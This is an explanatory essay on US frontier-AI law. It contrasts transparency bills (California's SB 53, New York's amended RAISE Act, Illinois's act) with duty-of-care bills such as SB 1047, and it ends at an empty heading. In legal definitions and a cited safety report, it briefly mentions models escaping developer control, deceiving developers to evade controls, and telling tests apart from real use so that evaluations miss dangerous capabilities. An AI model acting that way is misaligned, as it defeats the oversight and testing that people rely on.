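# Transparency-only AI safety laws and laws that mandate safety conduct

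## The two kinds of law and the dispute between them

Frontier models are the most capable AI models of their day, such as those that run ChatGPT and Claude. "Most capable" is a poor legal test, so American states define these models by the computing power used to train them. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. It places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, defines these as developers of such models that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

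A frontier AI framework is a document in which a developer explains how it assesses and reduces the gravest risks from its models. In many frameworks, the developer names a worrying capability, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, describes how it will test for that capability, and commits to certain safeguards if a model has it. Companies began writing these documents voluntarily. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, and noted that a few jurisdictions had begun to turn such practices into legal requirements.

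SB 53 broadly defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

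A legal minimum matters when harm is on that scale, because one developer's caution does little to protect the public from another's carelessness. In a hypothetical example, nine developers each have a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and a tenth has a 5 per cent chance. If the chances are independent, the public faces a total risk of about 5.9 per cent. The total would fall only to 5 per cent if the nine careful developers eliminated their own risk, but to about 1 per cent if the careless one met their standard. A safety regime that improves the average developer but not the worst one therefore leaves most of the risk in place.

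The threat of paying damages may not deter that developer either. Carrigan and Harrington (2015), in *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement*, describe the same problem among natural gas drillers. By the time contaminated groundwater is discovered, the driller may have closed or may be unable to pay, so it has reason to take too little care while drilling. An AI developer is in a similar position if its model could do more damage than the company is worth.

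### From disclosure to fixed safeguards

Laws on frontier models differ in how much they let the developer decide. The table lists them from loosest to tightest, with a simplified clause for each level.

| Step | A typical clause, in simplified wording | Who decides how much safety is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose | A developer shall post a description of the data it used to train its system. | The developer, which promises nothing |
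| Publish and follow | A large developer shall write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. | The developer, which must then keep its word |
| Publish, follow and be audited | A large developer shall also hire an independent auditor each year to check its compliance. | The developer, with an outsider checking |
| Meet a general standard | A developer shall take reasonable care to prevent its model from causing catastrophic harm. | A court |
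| Adopt a named safeguard | A developer shall maintain the ability to shut its model down completely. | The legislature |

California already had a transparency-only rule before SB 53. According to the bill digest in CalMatters' *SB 53*, the rule requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data. A developer whose training data is very poor can still comply by describing it.

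SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act both belong to the second step. According to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, all three states that have legislated so far use the same core template. Illinois became the third when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. Its law also requires a yearly independent audit of compliance, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) single out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* as the departure from the other two.

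An audit can check whether a developer followed its own framework (an adherence audit) or whether the framework is good enough (an adequacy audit). A developer with a weak framework could easily pass an adherence audit every year.

The fourth step requires reasonable care, and a court rather than the developer decides what that means. Reasonable care is the long-standing standard of negligence law, meaning what a sensible person in the same position would have done. A developer could therefore follow its own framework fully and still lose, because the court may find that a sensible developer would have promised more. At the fifth step the legislature chooses the measure itself, so nobody has to judge what is sensible. A single bill can combine several steps. SB 1047, the Californian bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required reasonable measures against critical harm, a shutdown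 capability and outside audits.

The main division in the table is between the third and fourth steps. Transparency laws are above it. They require a developer to disclose its safety practices, and often to follow them, but don't specify how safe those practices must be. Conduct laws are below it, and they set a standard that the developer's behaviour must meet.

People often call the Californian approach "transparency-only", but that label fits only the table's first row. The Assembly committee's analysis describes SB 53 as a light-touch bill that sets no particular standards for what developers disclose, but it also lists a duty to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a large developer that breaks it. A developer breaks the law if it promises to run a certain test before each release and then skips the test.

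Critics sometimes overlook the developer's duty to comply with its own framework. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit*, an essay that finds SB 53 inadequate, names three principal obligations (disclosing how the developer uses standards, publishing reports, and reporting incidents) but leaves out this one. This publish-and-follow duty does bind conduct, but it binds it to a text that the developer wrote. The legal minimum is therefore a self-set floor, meaning whatever level of safety the developer commits to in that text.

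### Three ways to regulate a risk

The choice between these designs is much older than AI. *Management-Based Regulation*, a 2003 article by Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, gave it its standard form by sorting rules into three types according to the stage of a firm's activity they regulate. Technology-based rules prescribe the means, such as a filter that a factory must install. Performance-based rules prescribe the result, such as an emissions limit that the factory may meet by any method. Management-based rules prescribe the planning, requiring the factory to study its own hazards, write down what it will do about them and keep the plan up to date.

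Each type suits different conditions. Technology-based rules work when firms resemble one another and the regulator knows of a measure that works for all of them. They are clear and easy to enforce, though Carrigan and Harrington warn that they can "freeze" technology by removing the reason to look for something better. Performance-based rules need an outcome that somebody can measure in time, which New Zealand lacked when it replaced prescriptive building rules with performance-based ones. Builders tried cheaper new materials before anyone had enough experience to know whether they would keep water out, and thousands of buildings were later found to be at risk of collapse.

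Companies can also game a measurable target. American fuel-economy rules set a laxer standard for light trucks than for cars, so manufacturers redesigned large cars to count as light trucks, and sales of sport utility vehicles rose sharply.

Management-based rules are for the remaining cases, where outcomes are hard to measure, firms differ from one another and the technology changes quickly. Frontier AI fits that description fairly well. A regulator cannot wait for a catastrophe in order to measure it, and the available substitute, testing models before release, has become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so tests could miss a dangerous capability.

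Coglianese and Lazer argue for this third type, management-based rules, because it gives responsibility to "those who possess the most information about risks and potential control methods" (quoted in Coglianese and Nash, *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*). In AI that means the developer, which has the unreleased models, the training data, the internal test results and the engineers who can interpret them. An agency has to ask for all of this, and the developer may have moved on to another model by the time the agency understands the answer. A rule that makes the developer do the analysis uses the developer's knowledge without requiring the state to acquire it first.

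The same gap in knowledge is also the main weakness of the approach. A regulator that knows too little to prescribe a safeguard may well know too little to tell a good plan from a bad one. Coglianese and Lazer concede that the conditions under which the other two types fail also make "good management" hard for government to identify. Carrigan and Harrington explain that a firm can then do the minimum or treat the required plan as a formality.

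Firms vary in how willingly they comply with the law. Robert Kagan and his collaborators studied pulp and paper mills in four countries. According to Coglianese and Nash's summary, the researchers found managers ranging from "true believers", who went beyond the law, to "environmental laggards", who resisted their basic legal obligations. A rule that relies on a firm's own effort will get very different results from these two groups.

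A management-based law can give the regulator, rather than the firm, the final say over a firm's safety plan. After the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 oil workers in 1988, Britain required each offshore operator to write a "safety case" for its installation, and the regulator must approve it. Norway also requires plans but does not require its regulator to approve them. Other versions of the management-based approach are weaker than SB 53 because they require a firm to write a plan but not to carry it out.

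In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue firmly for management-based rules as the main strategy for regulating AI. But they also discuss outside audits, regulators' access to a firm's documents, and requiring the regulator to approve a firm's plan where its past performance calls for closer control. They accept narrow fixed rules too where the right response is obvious, such as requiring a chatbot to give details of a crisis line when someone asks it for self-harm instructions. So a person can accept the argument about information and still think that SB 53 leaves too much to the developer.

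### What the two sides hold

Supporters of mandated conduct argue that a transparency-only law requires little of a developer that promises little. A developer can comply by writing that it will assess risks "as appropriate". Penalties for broken promises may encourage such vagueness, because precise promises are easier to break. They also consider public pressure a weak substitute for mandates, because most of the people a catastrophe would hurt are not the developer's customers, and the customers get a better model while bearing only a small share of the risk. Stanford Law School's essay criticizes SB 53 for expecting companies to describe what they do "rather than prove that what they are doing actually works". It adds that financial disclosure did not prevent the crash of 2008, although this does not show that disclosure had no effect. Because the developer most willing to publish a weak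 framework is also the one the public has most reason to fear, supporters of mandates want the law to set a minimum that applies whatever a developer's framework says.

Supporters of transparency-only laws reply that publication changes what developers do, and that fixed rules would become outdated. Once frameworks are public, outsiders can compare them and see which are weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lists who might use the comparison: regulators looking for gaps that call for new law, investors and business customers assessing their exposure, and campaigners. Liability for materially false statements gives readers some reason to believe what they read, and the duty to comply makes it harder for a developer to abandon a commitment quietly when a competitor gets ahead. Anthropic made this last argument in its letter supporting SB 53, which the California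 Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces, warning that without the law developers could face "growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". Fixed rules also require a legislature to know the right safeguard in advance, and a mistaken statute may stand for years, while a developer can revise its framework in weeks. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a ban on racial variables in AI systems, which sounds sensible but fails when a model picks up the same discrimination from postal codes.

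Much of this disagreement is about facts, and cases can help to settle it. The available cases are the state laws and the bill that came before them, a complaint that OpenAI broke its own framework, an intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face, the European Union's rules, and decades of experience with privacy policies and pollution plans. For each, the main questions are what the legal text required the company to do, whether the company could have escaped the duty by writing a weaker document, whether outsiders could tell if it had kept its word, and whether it faced any consequences if it had not. Where behaviour improved, a further question is whether the cause was publication, the threat of a penalty, or a fixed rule behind both.

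## The duties of care that California and New York dropped

Legislators in California and New York passed bills mandating safety conduct for frontier models before their states adopted transparency laws instead. Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) in December 2025 only after lawmakers agreed to replace most of its text.

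### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 reached Newsom after passing the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The term also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from serious crimes that a model committed with limited human oversight. Other harms of similar gravity counted too.

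Starting before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse and be able to shut it down promptly. The shutdown had to stop the training run and every copy under the developer's control, but not copies that outsiders had downloaded. The developer also had to write and follow a "safety and security protocol", the forerunner of SB 53's frontier AI framework.

Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards. If an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it beyond training and evaluation. The ban therefore allowed some risk, but it applied even if a company only used the model internally.

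From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer every year for compliance with the whole section of the bill, including the care duties and the ban, and not just with the developer's protocol. That broader scope would have made it partly an adequacy audit. A senior officer would also have had to sign a yearly statement to the attorney general, with an assessment of the risk that following the protocol would not be enough to prevent critical harm.

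Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident, meaning an event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Such incidents included the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), a critical failure of safety controls, and a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested.

The attorney general could sue for damages and for an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. Fines could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 per cent for later ones. If that computing power cost $200 million, the maximum fines would be $20 million and then $60 million. Fines applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety, a condition that did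 not apply to injunctions.

### How a court could have judged a weak protocol

SB 1047 let developers write their own protocols, just as SB 53 lets them write their own frameworks. But the protocol had to specify protections that, if they worked, would satisfy the developer's duty of reasonable care, so a weak protocol would itself have been a violation. The protocol also had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to check easily whether the developer had met them. A promise to test "as appropriate" would have failed this requirement. Following the protocol would not have been a complete defence either, because a separate clause required developers to use reasonable care in taking "other appropriate measures".

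The bill also listed what a court should consider in deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks, and whether the protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of developers with similarly powerful models.

That comparison is the bill's most practical safeguard against a developer that writes a weak safety protocol. A judge doesn't need to know how to make a model safe to see that four companies screen their models for help with biological weapons before release and a fifth does not. Publishing the protocols would have informed the public and also given courts evidence of what more careful companies were doing.

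The comparison is much less useful if all the companies loosen their protocols together. The California Legislature made it "relevant but not conclusive", so a court could still have found the whole industry careless. A federal appeals court did this in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), when it held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to pick up weather warnings, even though tug owners did not generally supply them. A judge would need confidence to do the same for a technology this new.

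### What New York passed and what it kept

RAISE passed both houses on 12 June 2025 but reached Hochul only in December (Berman and Oberfield, 2025). Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) cites sources who had seen her draft and said it replaced the original text with near-verbatim SB 53. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) adds that she reportedly threatened to veto the bill without these changes, and that its Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, negotiated to keep several of the original provisions.

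New York handles such bargains through chapter amendments. The governor signs the bill as passed, and the legislature then passes the agreed changes separately. According to Pozza, Scott and White (2026), the governor signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026. The original bill, passed in June, was to take effect ninety days after it became law, which by a simple count was 19 March, so New York's ban on unreasonably risky deployments was arguably in force for about a week.

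The table compares the version that passed in June, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), with its replacement, the Senate's *S. 8828*.

| Clause | Passed June 2025 | Signed 27 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates |
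| Deployment | Banned if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Allowed once the developer has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee |
| Safeguards | "Appropriate safeguards" against unreasonable risk | Whatever the developer's framework promises |
| Written document | A protocol describing reasonable protections that would appropriately reduce the risk | A framework describing in detail how the developer handles ten topics |
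| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, near misses included | Within 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent, but for a narrower list of events |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Injunctions | Available to the attorney general | Not mentioned |
| Rulemaking | None | A new office in the Department of Financial Services may write rules |
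| Start date | Ninety days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

The June version was less strict than some accounts suggest. Before the June vote, legislators had already removed a yearly outside audit, protections for whistleblowers, and a requirement that the protocol be specific enough for an outsider to check. The audit and whistleblower clauses appear in an earlier print of the bill from the New York State Senate, but Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists them among the things the later amendment removed.

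The amendment kept the 72-hour reporting window, but fewer events now trigger it. Under the June text, a developer had to report the theft of a frontier model's weights if the circumstances clearly raised the risk of critical harm. Under the signed text, it must report the theft only if it results in death or bodily injury, or leads to a catastrophe. Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* warned that Hochul's draft would require developers to report only after harm had occurred. The signed law requires a report without prior harm in one case, when a model deceives its developer to evade the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

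The change in who counts as a large developer matters for the problem of the least careful company. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) points out that many AI developers attract millions or billions in venture capital while earning little or no revenue. Such a company could train a model as powerful as any competitor's without being required to have a framework. It would still have to report incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but the fines for violating those duties apply only to large frontier developers.

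The amendment did broaden the law in places. It lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the amendment also dropped language limiting the developer's responsibility for harm that other people cause with its model. Large developers must now publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, which the June version did not require.

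New York's rulemaking power goes beyond anything in SB 53. The new office may adopt rules to implement the law and may consider further reporting and publication requirements. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports Hochul saying that the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". The rulemaking clause mentions reporting and publication but not safeguards, so a developer would have good grounds to challenge a kill-switch rule based on it. A new statute would be a safer basis for such a rule. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated team to enforce the existing law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

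### One weak protocol under four texts

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue spends $200 million on computing power to train a model above the 10^26 threshold. Its published protocol covers each topic on the statutory list in a sentence or two. Under it, staff will test for dangerous capabilities "by methods they consider suitable", and management will apply "such mitigations as it finds warranted". Staff find that the model gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. Management decides that a line in the terms of use forbidding this is sufficient mitigation, and prepares to release the model. The company has followed its protocol, and no one has yet been harmed.

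Under SB 1047, California could have acted before training began, because a protocol this vague would have broken the law. After the test results came in, the attorney general could have asked a court to block the release, citing the ban and competitors' stronger protocols. A fine of up to $20 million would have required proof of an imminent risk or threat to public safety. A finished model about to be released might meet that standard, but an inadequate protocol for a model that had not yet been trained probably would not.

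The June version of RAISE imposed its duties only at deployment, so the thin protocol would not have violated it during training. An attorney general who sued before the release would have had to persuade a judge to act on a threatened violation. Once the company released the model, the state could have sought both an order to withdraw it and a fine of up to $10 million. RAISE was stricter than SB 1047 in allowing the fine without any injury or imminent danger.

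SB 53 gives California much weaker grounds for acting against a company. Its text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the framework to describe how the company "approaches" each topic. If the company skips a topic, the attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million. The company must also publish a summary of its test results by the time it releases the model, and it faces the same fine for a materially misleading statement about them. If it honestly reports poor results and still releases the model, it has complied with the law.

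The signed RAISE Act leads to nearly the same result. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the two states' frameworks identical, but New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each topic, so one-sentence entries are riskier there. A short framework is more likely to violate that requirement than a weak one, because a company can describe a bad plan at length. Neither statute authorizes the state to stop the release. Both leave other laws in force, so an attorney general could seek an injunction under one of those, but only after finding one that the company had broken.

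The transparency laws do have one advantage in this example, because SB 53 and the signed RAISE Act require the developer to disclose the alarming test results by the day of release. SB 1047 would have given the developer up to 30 days after first use to send its assessment to the attorney general. The June version of RAISE would have required the developer to keep its test records but would not have required it to publish them. Both bills would have let a state block the model, but officials might not have known they had a reason to unless an employee came forward.

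### The case against the care standard

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill picked out models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also complained that it ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, and imposed stringent standards on even the most basic functions of a large one. He did not raise the usual objection to a duty of reasonable care, which is that it is vague, and he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

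A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and adds a revenue test for its main duties, so his objection about size can't explain why he accepted one bill and rejected the other. His point about stringent standards explains it better, since a badly aimed duty to publish does less harm than a badly aimed ban. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, did not believe Newsom found the bill insufficiently comprehensive, and pointed to heavy lobbying. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) lists Google, Meta and OpenAI among the opponents, with Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously in favour.

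Hochul did object to vagueness, writing in a memorandum that RAISE would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* similarly complained that the attorney general would have extraordinary discretion to decide what an "unreasonable risk" was. A court would have decided that after the attorney general had brought a case, but the threat of a $10 million suit can influence a company long before any judge rules. The charge of vagueness is fairer against New York's bill than against California's, because RAISE had no equivalent of SB 1047's list of things for a court to consider.

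The trade association NetChoice also argued, in *Gov. Hochul Should VETO the RAISE Act*, that the bill would hold developers responsible for "vague, unpredictable, and ill-defined misuses" by criminals. The June text had largely addressed this objection. It counted a harm inflicted by someone else against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the misuse was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and reasonable measures could have prevented or reduced it.

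Opponents also feared that a care standard would discourage research. This fear had some basis in SB 1047, which imposed duties before training, when a developer may not yet know what its model will be able to do. But neither bill's deployment ban covered training or evaluation, and a threshold of $100 million in computing costs excludes nearly all academic work. RAISE also exempted universities' academic research.

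Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are a harder case because developers cannot recall them and users can remove their safeguards. SB 1047 required a developer's testing to take account of later modifications, so a court might have found that publishing the weights of a very capable model was unreasonable in itself. The bill made some allowance for open release by limiting its shutdown duty to copies that the developer controlled. Anyone who used more than 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million to retrain a model also took on a developer's duties for the result. But the bill did not exempt open release, and it is hard to see how it could have, since making a model free to download does not make it less able to help people make biological weapons.

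The sponsors' main reply was that they were asking for little. ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* reports that Senator Scott Wiener described SB 1047 as codifying commitments that large AI companies had already made. That description understates the bill, because a court could have required more of a company than it had promised. In New York, Gounardes (2025), the Senate sponsor of RAISE, asked whether parents would let a child ride in a car without a seatbelt or airbags. But a seatbelt is a specific safeguard, so the comparison supports fixed rules better than it supports a general standard of care.

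In a letter to Hochul published by the Tech Oversight Project (2025), parents made a more relevant point when they described RAISE as "a basic duty of care as would apply in any other industry". Drivers, doctors and manufacturers must meet a standard just as loosely worded, but courts have spent generations working out what it means for them, usually after somebody was injured. The two AI bills would have required judges to apply it to a new technology before any injury, with almost no earlier decisions to guide them.

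### How far a vague standard binds

"Reasonable care" is vague in close cases but fairly clear in extreme ones. A company couldn't tell from the phrase whether it needs two more weeks of testing, and might delay a useful product to be safe. But the company in the example could hardly claim to be in doubt. The vagueness would mostly burden developers who are trying to comply, and would do little to protect a developer that had barely tried.

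Enforcing a duty of care before any harm occurred would still be difficult. The attorney general would have to find experts, obtain evidence from the company, and persuade a judge to block a product based on a forecast of harm. Frontier developers often replace their models within months, so a slow case might end after the model was retired. Courts would probably step in early only when the carelessness was flagrant.

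In less obvious cases, the standard would work mostly through the people who advise and check the developer. A company's lawyers would warn against publishing a protocol much weaker than a competitor's. SB 1047's auditor and signing officer would have had their own reasons to object. RAISE had neither by the time it passed, so more would have depended on the attorney general.

SB 1047 also contained specific duties that an inspector could verify, such as being able to shut a model down and having a protocol precise enough to check. More clauses like these would have answered Hochul's complaint about specificity, but the amendment she negotiated removed the standard instead.

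## California's SB 53: what a self-written framework must contain

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a working group how California should regulate frontier models instead. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace led the group, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, then added some of the report's recommendations to SB 53, which had begun as a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster.

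The draft that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection examined in July was stricter than the law Newsom signed on 29 September. The draft would have required developers to describe their tests and safeguards "in specific detail" and to publish their risk assessments for models they used internally. The committee added a yearly outside audit, starting in 2030, of whether each developer was following its own document.

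Lawmakers then narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly committee's September analysis. They dropped the audit, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and made the internal-use assessments confidential. They also removed the words "specific detail."

One change made the bill stricter. The July draft required a developer to "write, implement" and publish its document. The enacted text adds "comply with" and a fine for not complying. "Implement" may have meant much the same, but a company can no longer argue that it only had to set up a process, not follow it every time. The Senate approved the final version by 29 votes to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025).

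### Who has to write a framework

A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a model above the 10^26 threshold. Fine-tuning and other later training count towards that threshold. Only large frontier developers have to write a framework.

A company can't avoid this duty by promising little. But SB 53 has the same gap as New York's amended RAISE Act, in that a start-up with a powerful model but little revenue needs no framework, and the penalty clause doesn't apply to it. When it releases the model, it only has to publish a short report listing such things as its website, the release date and the languages the model supports. The Legislature knew about this gap and acknowledged in one of the law's findings that smaller companies' models may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed" if they do.

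The definition of catastrophic risk also limits what a framework must cover. The July draft covered models that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The final version covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A framework could therefore omit the risk of criminals directing a model, step by step, to shut down a power grid.

### Ten topics and the least a developer can write about them

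A framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics. The Assembly committee wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and that a developer need only explain "whether and how" it deals with catastrophic risks.

The table gives a hypothetical answer on each topic from a developer that wants to promise as little as possible. The last column shows which promises the attorney general could later prove the developer broke.

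| Required topic | A minimal answer | What would breach it |
|---|---|---|
| National, international and industry standards | "We follow new standards and adopt those we find useful." | Almost nothing |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | "A model crosses our threshold if senior staff judge that it could cause a catastrophe." | Never asking senior staff |
| Mitigations | "We apply the mitigations that senior staff consider warranted." | Skipping one that they had asked for |
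| Review before release or extensive internal use | "Management considers the test results before each decision." | Releasing a model before management has seen the results |
| Outside evaluators | "We consult outside experts where useful." | Almost nothing |
| Updates to the framework | "We revise this document when circumstances require." | Almost nothing |
| Security of unreleased weights | "Only staff who need the weights have access to them." | Giving access to the whole company |
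| Critical safety incidents | "Staff report incidents to management, which decides on a response." | Having no way for staff to report |
| Internal governance | "A senior executive is responsible for this framework." | Leaving the post empty |
| Risks from internal use | "We consider these risks as part of ordinary risk management." | Almost nothing |

Even this document would require someone senior to look at each model, and it would make it hard for an executive who had seen alarming test results to claim ignorance later. But none of the ten answers commits the company to running a particular test or to holding back a model that fails one.

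### Missing topics, empty answers and broken commitments

A developer can fall short of the framework duty in three ways, and SB 53 deals with them very differently.

If a company's framework omits a required topic, the attorney general can prove it by comparing the framework with the statute's list, and can seek a fine for failing to publish a "compliant document". Any competent lawyer would prevent this omission, so the rule will rarely catch a company that is trying to promise little.

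A company can also give an empty answer that mentions the topic without committing to anything an outsider could check. Whether this breaks the law is unclear. The attorney general could argue that "we apply mitigations as appropriate" doesn't describe an approach to anything. The Legislature's call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" in its findings would support that argument, as would the act's requirement that courts interpret it liberally. The company would reply that lawmakers deleted "specific detail" from the July draft and that a judge shouldn't put it back. The state would probably win against a sentence that only restates the topic, but it would have a harder time with answers like those in the table, most of which identify who decides or when.

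Finally, a developer can violate SB 53 by breaking a commitment in its framework. If the framework promises outside biologists two weeks with every model before release and they get three days, the company has broken the law even if the model turns out to be harmless. On this point SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047, whose fines required actual harm or an imminent danger. The complaint about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex alleges this kind of breach.

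With a cautious lawyer's help, a reluctant developer could meet all of these requirements without committing to any particular test or result. Its framework would cover every topic and state who makes each decision.

### Does describing safeguards mean having them?

SB 53 may be more demanding than the committee's summary suggests. One of the ten topics is "applying mitigations to address the potential for catastrophic risks", and a company can hardly describe how it applies mitigations if it has none. The definition of a framework supports this reading, since it requires "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A company that published a document saying it had no such protocols would arguably not have published a framework.

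The committee's phrase "whether and how" supports the opposite reading, since a developer could answer "whether" with "we don't". But the word "whether" appears in the committee's analysis, not in the law, so a court could give it little weight.

The clause on outside evaluators is a bigger problem for the demanding reading. It has the same grammar, requiring the developer to describe how it approaches "using third parties". If describing something meant having to do it, every large developer would need to hire outside evaluators. But the committee expected developers to disclose "whether" third parties were involved, and the report that accompanies each new model must give the "extent" of their involvement, which could be none.

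Mitigation is probably a special case because it appears in the definition as well as in the list. A court could reasonably hold that every framework needs some protocol for reducing catastrophic risk, but it would have no basis in the text for requiring a good one. Training a model to refuse certain requests is a mitigation, and so is a clause in the terms of use. The demanding reading would therefore require some mitigation rather than none, but a developer that wanted to promise little could easily comply.

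SB 53 mentions a standard of care only in its findings, where the Legislature says that "collective safety will depend in part on" developers "taking due care". The finding creates no duty and carries no fine, but victims of a catastrophe might still quote it in a negligence suit, because SB 53 leaves existing liability in place.

### Changing the promise

Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and update them "as appropriate". The penalty clause doesn't list missed reviews, so the state could most easily seek a fine for one if the developer had promised annual reviews in its framework.

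A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer may weaken the framework at any time, and the law sets no standard for the justification, so it would be enough to say that competitors don't run a particular test.

Publishing changes lets journalists and rivals compare the old and new versions of a framework, and a false explanation for a change could violate the ban on misleading statements. But SB 53 gives companies 30 days to publish a change and doesn't specify whether the change takes effect before publication. Suppose a company has promised a test that takes six weeks. It drops the promise on 1 March, releases the model on 2 March and publishes the change on 31 March. The attorney general would argue that the company had to comply with the framework on its website. The company would answer that a 30-day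 allowance is pointless if unpublished changes don't count.

### What developers must disclose about each model

Large developers must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how much outside parties were involved, and the other steps they took to follow the framework.

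The report covers only assessments that the company conducted under its framework, so a framework with few tests will produce a short report. The law also counts a model as deployed only when the developer makes it available to outsiders, so a company that keeps its most capable model for its own engineers doesn't have to publish a report on it.

Under a separate rule for models in internal use, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from that use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. A developer that has made no assessment has nothing to send. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* suggests that the office could tighten this rule by setting detailed reporting requirements. However, the enacted text requires the office only to set up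 a mechanism for submitting the summaries and doesn't expressly let it dictate their contents, so a company could challenge such requirements.

A developer may redact its public documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The developer initially decides which redactions are necessary, and SB 53 does not require an outsider to review that decision.

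SB 53's ban on false statements probably constrains a reluctant developer more than its rules on what a framework must contain. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large one may not mislead anyone about its compliance with its framework. The ban should also cover press releases and interviews, because it isn't limited to the documents that SB 53 requires. A company that publishes a thin framework can't then tell customers that it screens every model rigorously for biological risks if it doesn't.

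In September lawmakers added an exception for statements made in good faith that were also "reasonable under the circumstances". Both conditions must be met, so an executive who sincerely announced, without asking anyone, that the company had run every test might not qualify. A statement as vague as "We take safety seriously" doesn't need the exception, because nobody could prove it false.

### Which employees can raise the alarm

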